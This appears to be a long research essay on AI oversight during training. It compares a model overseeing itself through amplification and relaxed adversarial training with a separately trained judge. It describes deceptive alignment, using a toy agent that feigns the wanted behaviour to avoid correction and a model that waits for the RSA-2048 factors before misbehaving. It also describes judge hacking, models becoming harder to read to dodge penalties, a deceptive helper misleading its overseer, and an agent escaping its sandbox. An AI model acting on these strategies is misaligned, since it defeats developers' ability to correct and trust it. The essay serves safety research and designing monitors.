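# One Model or Two: Overseeing an AI in Training with Itself or with a Separately Trained Model

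## Overseers, amplification and competitiveness

Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A short program can score a game of Go, because the rules determine who won, and a person can score photograph labels. But some outputs, such as a plan for defending a large computer network, are beyond a short program and too big for any one person to check properly. Developers can have an AI model score these. They can use the model they are training, perhaps with extra time or human help, or train a second one for the job.

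The choice of judge affects how much training costs, how much information the judge has about the model, and whether the two have the same faults. If they do, the judge will miss the errors the developer most needs it to catch.

The *overseer* is the system whose judgments train, correct or check another model. The *trained model* is the model whose behaviour the developer is shaping. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, it is usually called the *policy*. The overseer supplies a *training signal*, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) defines as a way to evaluate how well a system is doing in order to help it learn.

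### How training goes wrong

*Outer alignment* concerns the signal itself. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether we would like a model that really was trying to do well on this signal. A small experiment shows how the answer can be no. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems, with rewards from a judge model that saw each problem and proposed solution but never the correct answer. On a problem about how many pictures three children drew in total, the trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the solution. With one mid-sized judge, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% during training, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A model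 that maximises this judge's approval writes plausible solutions whether or not they are correct, which is not what we want from it.

*Inner alignment* concerns what the trained model ends up pursuing, given the training signal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either goal earns full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek doors would go to the doors, while one that had learned to seek red things would go to the furniture.

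The worst case of this is *deceptive alignment*, in which the model has an objective of its own, understands what its training rewards, and behaves well to keep training from changing that objective. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example on a three-by-three grid, where the developer wants the agent to walk to corner A but the agent wants to reach corner B. The agent has five episodes, and the developer corrects it only after each of the first two. If it heads for B immediately, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, nobody corrects it and it can reach B in the remaining three, so it reaches B more often by pretending. The argument applies only to an agent that cares about later episodes, has some model of what its training selects for, and expects the correction to stop at some point. Hubinger and colleagues leave open how likely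 each condition is.

Both examples are hard to judge for an overseer that reads only outputs. It gives the red-seeker and the door-seeker identical scores as long as the doors are red, and the deceptive agent's first two episodes look perfect. Hubinger therefore wants overseers to use *transparency tools*, methods for inspecting a network's internal workings. For the same reason, it matters a great deal whether the overseer can understand what the trained model understands.

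### Amplification

A model with help can be a better judge than the same model without it. This idea made it respectable to have a model oversee itself, which otherwise sounds circular. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building the training signal for a hard task from the model's answers to easier ones, with a human to coordinate them. In Hubinger's notation, Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to the model M.

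OpenAI's network example will do for one round. The question is how to defend a collection of servers and routers.

1. H asks M a first sub-question: what attacks could hit the servers?
2. H asks M a second: what attacks could hit the routers?
3. With both answers in hand, H asks M how those attacks might interact.
4. H combines the three answers into an answer to the original question.
5. The developer trains M to give that final answer directly from the original question, without the human or the sub-questions.

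Steps 1 to 4 are the amplification. Step 5 is the *distillation*, which trains a single model to do the work of the whole team. At the start, M answers at random and H does all the work. Each new M can answer harder sub-questions, which makes the next Amp(M) better too, so M's training target keeps improving. Splitting the problem into parts is only an aid to training, and Christiano and colleagues expect that M will often solve the problem by a quite different route. If M imitated Amp(M) perfectly, the process would reach a fixed point, M = Amp(M), which amounts to an enormous tree of humans consulting one another.

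The evidence in 2018 was modest. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. They acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can split up messy real problems in the same way.

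In the round above, Amp(M) supplies answers for M to copy. It can also score M's answers, or inspect M for signs of dangerous behaviour so that the developer can penalise M for what the inspection finds (the idea behind relaxed adversarial training). In each case the overseer is the amplified version of the model it oversees, which is the *amplification property*. Its main appeal, argued in Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), is that Amp(M) should know about whatever M knows about because it is built from M, so M has less room to exploit facts that its overseer has missed. There is no such reason to presume that a separately trained judge knows what M knows.

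But this presumption is weaker than it looks. Hubinger notes that M could move beyond the targets it learned from, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same thing. The human's contribution can also shrink, because he allows M to replace H some of the time to save labour. The more often it does, the closer the overseer comes to being M with more time to think, and the overseer then shares M's flaws.

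### Four kinds of "same" and "separate"

The choice between "the same model" and "a separate model" covers at least four options, which depend on two stages of training. In *pretraining*, which is long and expensive, a model learns from a huge body of text. *Fine-tuning* is shorter and adapts the model to a purpose.

| Overseer | What it is | What it adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live model | The trained model with its current weights, judging its own outputs | Computation for the judging |
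| Frozen copy | An earlier snapshot of the trained model, no longer updated | The judging, plus storage for a second set of weights |
| Fork | A model fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained base | A second fine-tuning run as well |
| Independently pretrained overseer | A model that shares no pretraining run with the trained model | A second pretraining run, unless the developer can borrow a finished model |

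Writers often fail to distinguish between kinds of overseer. Hubinger notes that DeepMind's proposal for recursive reward modelling, in which AI agents help a person to judge other agents, allows the agents to be completely separate, share parameters or be copies of one another. These options differ greatly in cost. Researchers who worry that a model will favour its own answers commonly use "a different model" as judge, and seem to assume that any different model is good enough.

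A judge's bias toward a student model depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student models on text from different large models and had large models judge the results. They measured how far a judge's win rate for its "own" student exceeded the average across both judges. The excess was 23.6% when the judge had written the student's training text, 19.3% when one of the two large models descended from the other, 8.9% when they belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series of one family. An overseer's relation to the model it trains is somewhat different from a judge's relation to a student's teacher, but a similar pattern would not be surprising.

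A frozen copy stays fixed while the live model keeps training, so it cannot pick up faults that the live model acquires later. For this reason, Hubinger suggests using an old version that the developer already trusts. But a frozen copy also becomes outdated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a policy drifts during training towards outputs that a fixed evaluator can no longer judge reliably. Updating the evaluator alongside the policy addresses the drift, but the survey warns that the two may settle into a new and better-hidden form of cheating. Developers must also decide whether to freeze or update forks and independent overseers.

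There is some reason to think that the base a fork shares with the policy still matters, even though the fork has its own weights, its own fine-tuning data and perhaps its own team. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write only sequences of numbers. A "student" trained on the numbers acquired the trait, but only if the two had the same base model or behaviourally matched ones. The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in models with public weights and found that it appeared or disappeared depending on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights. It vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. They could not check OpenAI's models, where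 the effect had been reliable, because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning procedure. A student that copies a teacher's text also gets far more from it than a policy gets from a judge's scores. I therefore take the result only as a reason to be suspicious of forks.

Pretraining two models independently doesn't make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate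 models make more similar mistakes, and that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

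A developer wants a judge to be competent as well as independent. Wang's policies came from the Qwen2.5 family. For the smaller policy, Wang tried judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families and measured how much worse each became at rejecting wrong answers during training, on a scale where 0 means no worse than at the start and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. The Qwen judge, from the policy's own family, did best at 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the Llama judge and 0.85 for the OLMo judge. It was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began, which probably explains the result. The models were tiny and the runs few, but they show that an unrelated judge can be a worse choice than a competent one from the policy's own family.

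### What a developer can afford

With an unlimited budget, a developer could pretrain several overseers from scratch and use them all. Hubinger's paper makes cost half of the test that every proposal has to pass, and it splits "competitiveness" into two questions that people tend to treat as one.

*Training competitiveness* is whether a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train this way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. A method can have one without the other. Hubinger discusses a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics, which might be affordable to build and very good at protein folding, yet leave most of the demand for AI unmet. Training an agent through long interaction with the real world, by contrast, might produce exactly what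 customers want but be too expensive for any leader to do without losing its lead.

The choice of overseer mainly affects training competitiveness, since a developer can usually stop using the overseer after training, but it can also affect performance. When Wang replaced the judge with a check against the correct answers, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Under the judges, neither policy improved detectably, and an overseer's low cost doesn't make training more competitive if the model learns nothing from it.

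Hubinger argues that a training method must be affordable as well as safe. Doing nothing has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe, but he calls it "equally unacceptable" because it doesn't change what would have happened anyway. A safe method that is too expensive to use has much the same effect, because developers who cannot afford it will train their systems some other way. Hubinger therefore asks that a proposal reduce the overall danger, whether by giving others a model of how to build safe systems, by producing an AI that can help with alignment research, or by giving its owners a decisive advantage that they can use to make the world safer.

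The argument assumes there is no global agreement not to build advanced AI, a possibility Hubinger sets aside as outside the paper's scope. If rivals had all agreed to stop, or to bear the same costs, no developer would lose its lead by using an expensive overseer, and the case against one would be much weaker. Even without an agreement, the definition allows some extra expense, because it assumes a developer who starts out ahead and can give up part of that lead for safety. Hubinger doesn't say how large a reasonable lead is. Whether it would be enough to cover a second model depends on how big that model has to be and how often it has to run.

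## One model overseeing itself: amplification with an oversight penalty

The easiest overseer to obtain is the model the developer is already training. One of the proposals in Hubinger's 2020 comparison, *imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training*, uses this model, M, to oversee itself, so the developer doesn't pretrain or fine-tune a second model. M learns to imitate Amp(M), which is the human H answering questions with M's help, and to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it. Its safety depends on whether a developer can trust a model, given some help, to inspect itself.

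### Two signals from one overseer

A cycle of training goes roughly like this.

1. The developer copies the current M to serve as H's helper.
2. H answers a batch of questions with the helper, and the developer trains M to give the answers directly, as in the network example.
3. H inspects M, using the helper and transparency tools, and estimates how likely M is to do something catastrophic.
4. The developer adjusts M to lower that estimate.
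5. The improved M replaces the helper, and the cycle begins again.

M trains on both signals together, so the training in steps 2 and 4 really happens at once. If D is the distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s, and P is the probability of catastrophe as Amp(M) judges it, training tries to reduce

D + λP,

where the developer chooses λ to set how heavily the penalty counts.

Imitation is supposed to ensure outer alignment. With unlimited data and perfect training, M would answer as the tree of humans would, and Hubinger hopes that the tree is safe because people do all the thinking in it. But real training is finite, and a model that gives the right answers may still have learned the wrong goal, like the maze agent that learned to seek red things. The penalty is meant for that case, and it shouldn't change what perfect training would produce, as long as some model can both imitate the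 tree and convince the overseer that it is safe.

Amp(M) can also give M approval instead of answers to copy. This may teach M more per question if people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, and M could then have ideas that no human would have had. Christiano and colleagues suspected in 2018 that many important applications would need this kind of reward. But approval rewards M for whatever H likes, including bad ideas that sound good, and Hubinger worries that M would become more likely to hide facts from H. Since H also relies on M's help for the inspection, this would make the overseer less reliable as well as the answers.

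### Situations that nobody can construct

A developer can look for dangerous behaviour by testing M on many inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* includes a simple model of how much reassurance this gives. Suppose M behaves acceptably for m training steps, will then take n steps in use, and has the same unknown chance of misbehaving at every step. If every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, the probability that M misbehaves at least once in use is n/(m + n + 1). Reducing this to 1% takes about 99 training steps without misbehaviour for every step in use, which is infeasible for a system with millions of users.

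A deceptive model makes matters worse, because its chance of misbehaving varies from step to step. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that nobody had factorised by 2019. A model could behave perfectly until it sees the two factors in its input. To catch it with a test, the developer would have to factorise the number, but the model can recognise the factors just by multiplying them.

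Christiano avoids this problem by letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it, which is why the method is called *relaxed adversarial training*. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is such a description, or *pseudo-input*, and anyone can write it without knowing the factors. Amp(M) looks for a pseudo-input on which M is likely to behave unacceptably, then judges what M would do there, and the developer penalises M accordingly. Hubinger also considers using a separately trained adversary. "Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here that excludes honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful.

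Some descriptions are unfair. No model can behave well on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", so Christiano wanted to rule such descriptions out. Hubinger allows them but weights each description α by how likely it is to come up:

penalty = P(α) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given α).

Amp(M) estimates both probabilities. If it estimates a 30% chance that M will encounter the factors of RSA-2048 in use, and a 90% chance that M will misbehave when it does, the penalty is 0.27. For the unfair description, the conditional probability is close to 1 whatever M is like, but for a safe model P(α), and therefore the penalty, is close to 0. The product never exceeds M's total probability of misbehaving, but it leaves out any misbehaviour that α doesn't cover, so the adversary has to find the description that maximises the product.

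Nobody runs M on the factors, so Amp(M) has to use M's internals to predict what M would do. Recent results on this kind of prediction are discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a record of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agents were given three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them improved predictions over the transcript alone. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, where auditors looked for behaviours that researchers had planted. One likely reason is that the tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour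 without connecting them. One tool stated the causal link for just 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

Hubinger's scheme has some protection against poor tools, because Amp(M) doesn't have to prove that M is dangerous. It can stay uncertain by default and keep penalising M until M is transparent enough for it to be confident. But the scheme then depends on there being a model that does its job well, that training can find without too much trouble, and that Amp(M) can confirm to be safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical of his conditions, and if no such model exists, a careful overseer will keep penalising M indefinitely.

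### A check or a penalty

In *intermittent oversight*, the same overseer, Amp(M), inspects M whenever the helper changes, but the developer doesn't train M on the result. If Amp(M) finds something wrong, the developer fixes the problem or tries another approach. The advantage of the penalty is that it can steer M away from deception before it starts, whereas under intermittent oversight M may become deceptive between inspections and then try to hide this from the next one.

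The drawback is that M can avoid the penalty either by being safe or by becoming harder to read, and training rewards both equally. A reader of *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* objected that the method might in effect train the AI to be deceptively aligned. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work until M becomes deceptive. Before then, nothing is trying to trick the overseer, and the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which training happens to find a model that scores well for the wrong reasons. He thought this could be solved if the overseer enforced some easily verified property that rules out deception. His candidate is *myopia*, where M chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the human tree's answer, rather than by the output's effects.

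This reply is too optimistic about ordinary overfitting. Training taught the small models in Wang's experiment to get wrong solutions accepted, even though, as far as anyone knows, they weren't trying to deceive their judge. An overseer that judges myopia may be harder to fool than one that judges school maths, but Hubinger offered no experiment to show this.

Passing a check is better evidence of alignment if the check was kept out of training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes a hypothetical developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time, and whose alignment test is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. If the developer instead trains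 models until they pass, passing is only weak evidence of alignment. The post compares this to Bob putting up a poster that offers a million pounds to the first person who can say "I want a million pounds" in French. The first passer-by doesn't speak French, but looks the phrase up with ChatGPT and takes the money.

By the same arithmetic, only 180 of the 1,000 models pass an intermittent check, so the developer has to train between five and six models for each one that passes, and that one has even odds of being aligned. For a developer with a small lead, this is probably worse than paying for a second overseer. Hubinger likewise warns that intermittent oversight stops being competitive if models hardly ever pass the check, which is the main practical argument for training on the check. A weak test is of little use either way. The post acknowledges that if 1% of models are aligned, and those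 are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned to just 2%.

Developers can train on some measures of alignment and hold others in reserve. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to the post, points out that there are many imperfect measures, some of them already part of ordinary training objectives. The reserved measures determine how well a developer can still measure alignment after training. Splitting the measures this way is sensible, but it is harder when a model oversees itself. M can do whatever the helper does in carrying out the reserved check, so M may be able to predict the verdict. Hubinger lists something close to this among his hard cases: a model that uses its own sense of what is acceptable to predict where the overseer won't object, and misbehaves only there.

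### What the overseer has to know

So far, the case for using M as its own overseer has mostly been cost. The more interesting argument is about what the overseer knows, and it starts from a problem Christiano calls *informed oversight*. Suppose an agent writes a novel by copying most of it from an obscure book. A judge who reads only the novel may give it a high score, and a cleverer judge will do no better without knowing the book. The agent knows something that affects how good its output is, and the overseer doesn't. A similar problem can arise when an agent defending a network knows that its latest change only stopped the alarm from ringing, and the overseer doesn't know this.

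An overseer that knew everything the agent knows wouldn't have this problem. Let U(a) be how good action a really is, and suppose the overseer rewards each action with its best estimate of U(a).

1. The trained agent chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ earns more reward.
2. The overseer therefore expects a₁ to be better than a₂.
3. The agent knows nothing relevant that the overseer doesn't, so no fact in the agent's possession would overturn that estimate.
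4. Anyone who trusts the overseer's beliefs above the agent's, and above their own, should agree with the choice.

Without the third step the argument fails, because the agent might have chosen a₁ precisely on account of something the overseer missed.

Christiano tried to define this requirement precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*. A question-answering system is *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation, including one that never states its beliefs. He thinks the alignment of iterated amplification depends largely on whether the human tree has this property. It may not, because some kinds of reasoning could work even though no team of humans, however large, can follow them. Hubinger's proposal requires less, because his overseer only has to be better informed on questions relevant to oversight. But most of those questions are about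 how M works, so Amp(M) still has to know more about M than M does.

He expects it to, because Amp(M) is built from M. H can ask M about any fact M uses, and when M learns something new, the next helper has that knowledge too.

The weakest step is from using a fact to being able to report it. M might answer correctly without being able to tell H what its answer rests on. Researchers now study this question as *privileged access*, the idea that a model can explain its own workings better than another model can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the target. They picked out features of its internal activity that each respond to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. They then trained several models to describe in words what a given feature responds to, and scored the descriptions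 against reference ones. They also had the models describe whole internal states, which the models hadn't trained on, and tested how well those descriptions predicted the target's activity. Both scores below are out of 100.

| Model giving the description | Relation to the target | Features | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Same base, further fine-tuning | 77.1 | 46.9 |
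| Llama-3-8B | Previous release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Much larger, same family | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated, similar size | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target beat a model nearly nine times its size, as Hubinger's argument requires. But its close relatives did about as well on features, and the previous release also matched it on whole states, so a fork would seem to have most of the same access. The larger Llama's disadvantage came partly from its different internal format. It scored only 63.9 on features until Li and colleagues gave it a pre-trained converter from the target's format to its own. The target also needed training to do well, scoring 40.1 when simply asked to describe its own features. So H can't assume that M will report information just because M has it, and the developer may have to train for that separately.

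Other evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting what they would do next, even when the outside models were stronger. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than that of other models. On this evidence, the knowledge argument gives some reason to prefer a self-overseer to an unrelated model, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a fork.

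None of these experiments tested the most important case, a model with a reason to conceal something. Some dangers are also unknown to M itself. Hubinger discusses a model that isn't deceptive now but would become so with more time to think or more information about its situation. H can't discover this by asking M what it is planning, because M has no plan yet. The overseer has to work out what M would become, and sharing M's knowledge gives it no special advantage in doing that.

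The overseer also isn't guaranteed to be stronger than the model it inspects. Because the inspection happens whenever the helper changes, Amp(M) is always at least as strong as any target that M has learned to imitate. But M can become stronger than those targets by compressing what they do, so Amp(M) isn't guaranteed to be stronger than M itself. Hubinger considers substantial compression necessary for the method to be competitive, since M has to do alone what H and the helper did together. The guarantee is therefore less useful the more efficiently the method trains a capable model. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it in a network is easier than finding it.

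### When the model corrupts its overseer

So far we have assumed that the helper does its best to find M's faults. But if M is deceptive and the helper is a copy of M, the helper may mislead H about where to look. Hubinger calls this the *recursion problem*: how can Amp(M) behave acceptably when M doesn't? He distinguishes it from the *oversight problem*, which is how even a well-behaved Amp(M) could turn a bad M into a good one. A separately trained overseer might be incompetent or share M's blind spots, but it doesn't automatically acquire the faults that M develops during training.

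Hubinger replies that the scheme only has to work for the versions of M that training passes through, not for every possible M, so it is enough to stop a bad one from arising. A human matters most at the beginning, when M is simple and can't contribute much. Later, the developer can use an older version of M that is already trusted to help inspect newer ones.

Suppose the developer trusts checkpoint 0 and has saved 64 later checkpoints. Amp(M₀), meaning H with checkpoint 0 as helper, inspects checkpoint 64 and finds a fault. Finding where the fault first appeared could take 63 more inspections if the other checkpoints are checked one by one. A binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range each time, takes six. If the fault first appeared at checkpoint 43, the search goes as follows.

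| Inspection | Checkpoint | Result | Fault began in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Clean | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | Faulty | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | Clean | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | Faulty | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | Clean | 43–44 |
| 6 | 43 | Faulty | 43 |

The developer goes back to checkpoint 42 and retrains from there, changing something so that the fault doesn't return.

The search works reliably only if a fault stays once it appears. If a fault had appeared at checkpoint 20, vanished by checkpoint 30 and come back at 43, the clean result at 32 would have made the search miss the first appearance, and the developer would retrain from a model that had previously had the fault. This could happen because a deceptive model would try to hide its fault. The inspections also have to be right. A mistaken "clean" result at checkpoint 48 would make the search identify 49 as the first faulty checkpoint, and the developer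 would restart from 48, which already has the fault. If each inspection were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all six would be right about 74% of the time.

The schedule depends on an unknown number, r, which Hubinger defines as the smallest number of steps after which a new model could fool the old overseer. He has the overseer inspect the whole sequence one step before that. In the example, r would have to be at least 65. The scheme can still work if a model becomes unacceptable much sooner, as long as it can't yet pass for acceptable. If training proceeds gradually, the developer can hope to inspect often enough, but a sudden jump in ability could enable M to fool its overseer between two inspections.

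Using an older helper also weakens the argument that the overseer necessarily knows whatever M knows. Checkpoint 0 doesn't know what M learned over the next 64 checkpoints, so H and the extra time have to make up the difference. A single helper can't fully match M's knowledge and also be certain to lack M's latest faults. The safer option is the older helper, which amounts to oversight by a frozen copy and still avoids training a second model.

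### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the imitation half of this scheme before Hubinger added the penalty. One of their five tasks was like a parcel game in which each of 64 people has one fixed person to pass the parcel to, and no two people pass to the same one. The task is to say where the parcel will be after, for example, 40 passes. The hand-written program that stood in for the human asked the model where the parcel would be after 20 passes, and then where a parcel starting from there would be after another 20. For an odd number of passes, it looked up the last one itself. Because the program could look up single passes, the model never needed to see a correct answer to a long question.

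Christiano and colleagues wanted to consult the stand-in as little as possible, since a real human's time would be expensive. They ran four processes in parallel:

1. The stand-in answered questions with the model's help, and the system recorded each decision it made.
2. A second learned component, the *human predictor*, trained on those records to choose sub-questions and combine answers in the same way.
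3. The predictor took over the stand-in's role and produced a much larger number of answers with the model's help.
4. The model trained on those answers.

The stand-in had to handle between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, depending on the task. The predictor had to keep learning throughout, because the model's answers to sub-questions kept changing as it improved. So even this early version of self-oversight included a component trained specifically to help with judging, although its job was far simpler than the model's.

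Computation doubled because producing the training answers took about as much computation as learning from them. Producing one answer took 3 to 10 calls each to the model and the predictor, but the model trained on each answer about ten times before the system discarded it. If a developer used each answer only once, the overseer would need far more computation, relative to training, than it did in these experiments.

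Training began with problems of size 8 and moved up towards 64 whenever the model matched its targets at least 85% of the time. The amplified model was always more accurate than the model learning from it, as the theory requires, but errors accumulated as the problems got harder. To answer a harder question correctly, the amplified model needed correct answers to several easier ones. If the model answers 95% of sub-questions correctly and the final answer depends on two of them, the final answer will be right only about 90% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

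For the helper, Christiano and colleagues used a running average of the model's weights over about the last thousand batches of training, because early trials suggested that this was more stable than using the current version. A slightly outdated helper was therefore already useful in 2018, for reasons unrelated to deception. The experiments provide no evidence about deception, because nobody inspected the model for hidden goals and the parcel-passing task gave it no reason to have any.

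## Two models trained together: amplification alongside reinforcement learning

A model that oversees itself must both do the work its developer wants and help a human find its faults. The last proposal in Hubinger's comparison, *amplification alongside RL + relaxed adversarial training* (RL is reinforcement learning), divides these jobs between two models. An agent, π, learns by trial and reward in some environment. A question-answering system, M, helps a human, H. H working with M's help is called Amp(M), and it oversees both π and M. When training ends, the developer deletes π and uses only M.

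In this scheme π serves as a kind of teacher for M, so deleting π need not waste what it learned about how to act. The developer trains π with the most powerful methods available, and M learns to explain to H what π is doing and how to do the same. If this works, the developer gets the skills that RL discovered in a model that was never trained on the reward.

### Five training signals

The proposal trains π on two signals and M on three.

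| Model | Signal | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| π | Reward from the environment | Makes π skilled |
| π | Probability of deceptive or catastrophic behaviour by π, as judged by Amp(M) | Stops π from doing harm during training |
| M | Distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s | Pulls M towards the human tree |
| M | Error in Amp(M)'s predictions of π's actions and the environment's responses | Gives H an understanding of π and of how to match its performance |
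| M | Probability of deceptive or catastrophic behaviour by M, as judged by Amp(M) | Keeps the model that people will use safe |

With R for π's expected reward, L for Amp(M)'s prediction error, and D and P for distance and probability of catastrophe as before, training tries to increase

R − κP(π)

for the agent, and to reduce

D + βL + λP(M)

for the question-answerer. The developer chooses the weights κ, β and λ and can change them as training goes on.

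The prediction error L is the new part. To see how one round of prediction might work, suppose π defends a simulated company network and earns a reward for every hour the servers stay up.

1. H asks M what π is reacting to.
2. M replies that a router is sending unusual traffic, and that π usually isolates such routers.
3. H predicts that π will cut off the router and that traffic will then fall.
4. π acts, and the developer compares H's prediction with what happened.
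5. The developer adjusts M so that its replies lead H to better predictions.

The developer scores H's prediction here, not M's, so M has to express what it has learned about π in a form a person can use.

### Why keep the agent separate

Imitating people may not produce a competitive system. Hubinger expects imitation of human language to be enough for highly cognitive work, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. If building very powerful systems requires reinforcement learning, a developer who avoids it will fall behind.

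Daniel Kokotajlo described the resulting problem in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), where "prosaic" means using roughly today's methods. Suppose the most capable AI comes from training huge networks on a collection of video games. A developer who trains only on a safety scheme, such as imitating humans, will get a weaker system. One who trains the game-playing agent first and then retrains it for safety may be starting with an agent that already has its own objectives and a reason to hide them. Kokotajlo later softened the argument because the most capable AI might not be an agent.

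Christiano replied that he normally imagines doing both kinds of training at once. At every point there would be an agent and a question-answerer that "knows everything the agent knows", and they would improve together. He thought a question-answerer added at the end would be less capable than the agent, because it couldn't draw on the patterns the agent had learned from its main objective. It would then be too weak to provide a good reward or recognise catastrophic behaviour. Hubinger's proposal is one way to train the two together.

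Separate models also allow M's training to stay myopic, or short-sighted. RL teaches π to choose actions for their later effects, since an agent defending a network can earn more reward by taking a server offline today if that prevents a longer outage tomorrow. M's training signals measure only its present answer, for example how close it is to Amp(M)'s answer or how well it helps H predict the next step. These signals are all compatible with myopia, which Hubinger hopes an overseer can verify more easily than it can detect deception.

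A non-myopic M, one that plans ahead, could reduce its losses in ways the developer wouldn't want. Hubinger notes that even in plain imitative amplification, such an M might give simpler, less useful answers so that the human who consults it becomes easier to predict. With two models, M could also make π easier to predict. Amp(M) sets the penalty on π, so M could do this by making H suspicious of anything complicated that π does.

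But Hubinger acknowledges that it may be hard for M to predict a far-sighted agent while staying myopic itself. To predict the next move of an agent that plans a week ahead, M may have to work out the week's plan. The overseer must then distinguish a model that works out a plan to make a prediction from one that intends to follow the plan. In the same paper, Hubinger calls it an open question whether anyone can draw a sensible line between modelling and optimising.

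Prediction isn't automatically safe either. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that developers might use large language models safely as predictors by conditioning them to predict desirable outputs, but warned of potentially fatal problems. In the two-model scheme, M has to predict π's behaviour whether or not it is desirable.

The separation helps most with outer alignment. The developer deploys only M, so π's reward doesn't have to describe what people really want. For example, rewarding π for keeping servers up is a poor way to define network security, but π won't be deployed. The developer can gradually increase the relative weight of imitation until M's ideal behaviour is that of the human tree. Hubinger argues that even without this increase, a perfectly trained M would match the tree, provided that the tree can fully predict π and its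 environment and the developer keeps some weight on imitation.

π can still do damage before the developer deletes it. A capable and deceptive π could break out of its sandbox, or choose its actions in order to influence what M learns from them. Amp(M) therefore has to oversee π well enough to prevent a disaster during training. This is a lower standard than π would have to meet if people were going to use it, but it isn't a low one, because one escape might be enough.

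### What the overseer knows about the agent

The earlier argument for self-oversight still applies when Amp(M) inspects M, because Amp(M) is an amplified version of M, but it fails when Amp(M) inspects π. For example, π might learn from a million simulated attacks that a certain router fails under heavy load. The way Amp(M) is built doesn't ensure that H and M have this information too, so M has to learn it separately.

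The prediction loss can restore this knowledge when it affects what π does. If π always routes traffic around the weak router, H will predict badly until M's answers include the fact that π avoids it. To predict what π will do when the load is light, H may also need to know why π avoids it. Hubinger hopes this training will make Amp(M) good enough at predicting π to foresee it becoming deceptive.

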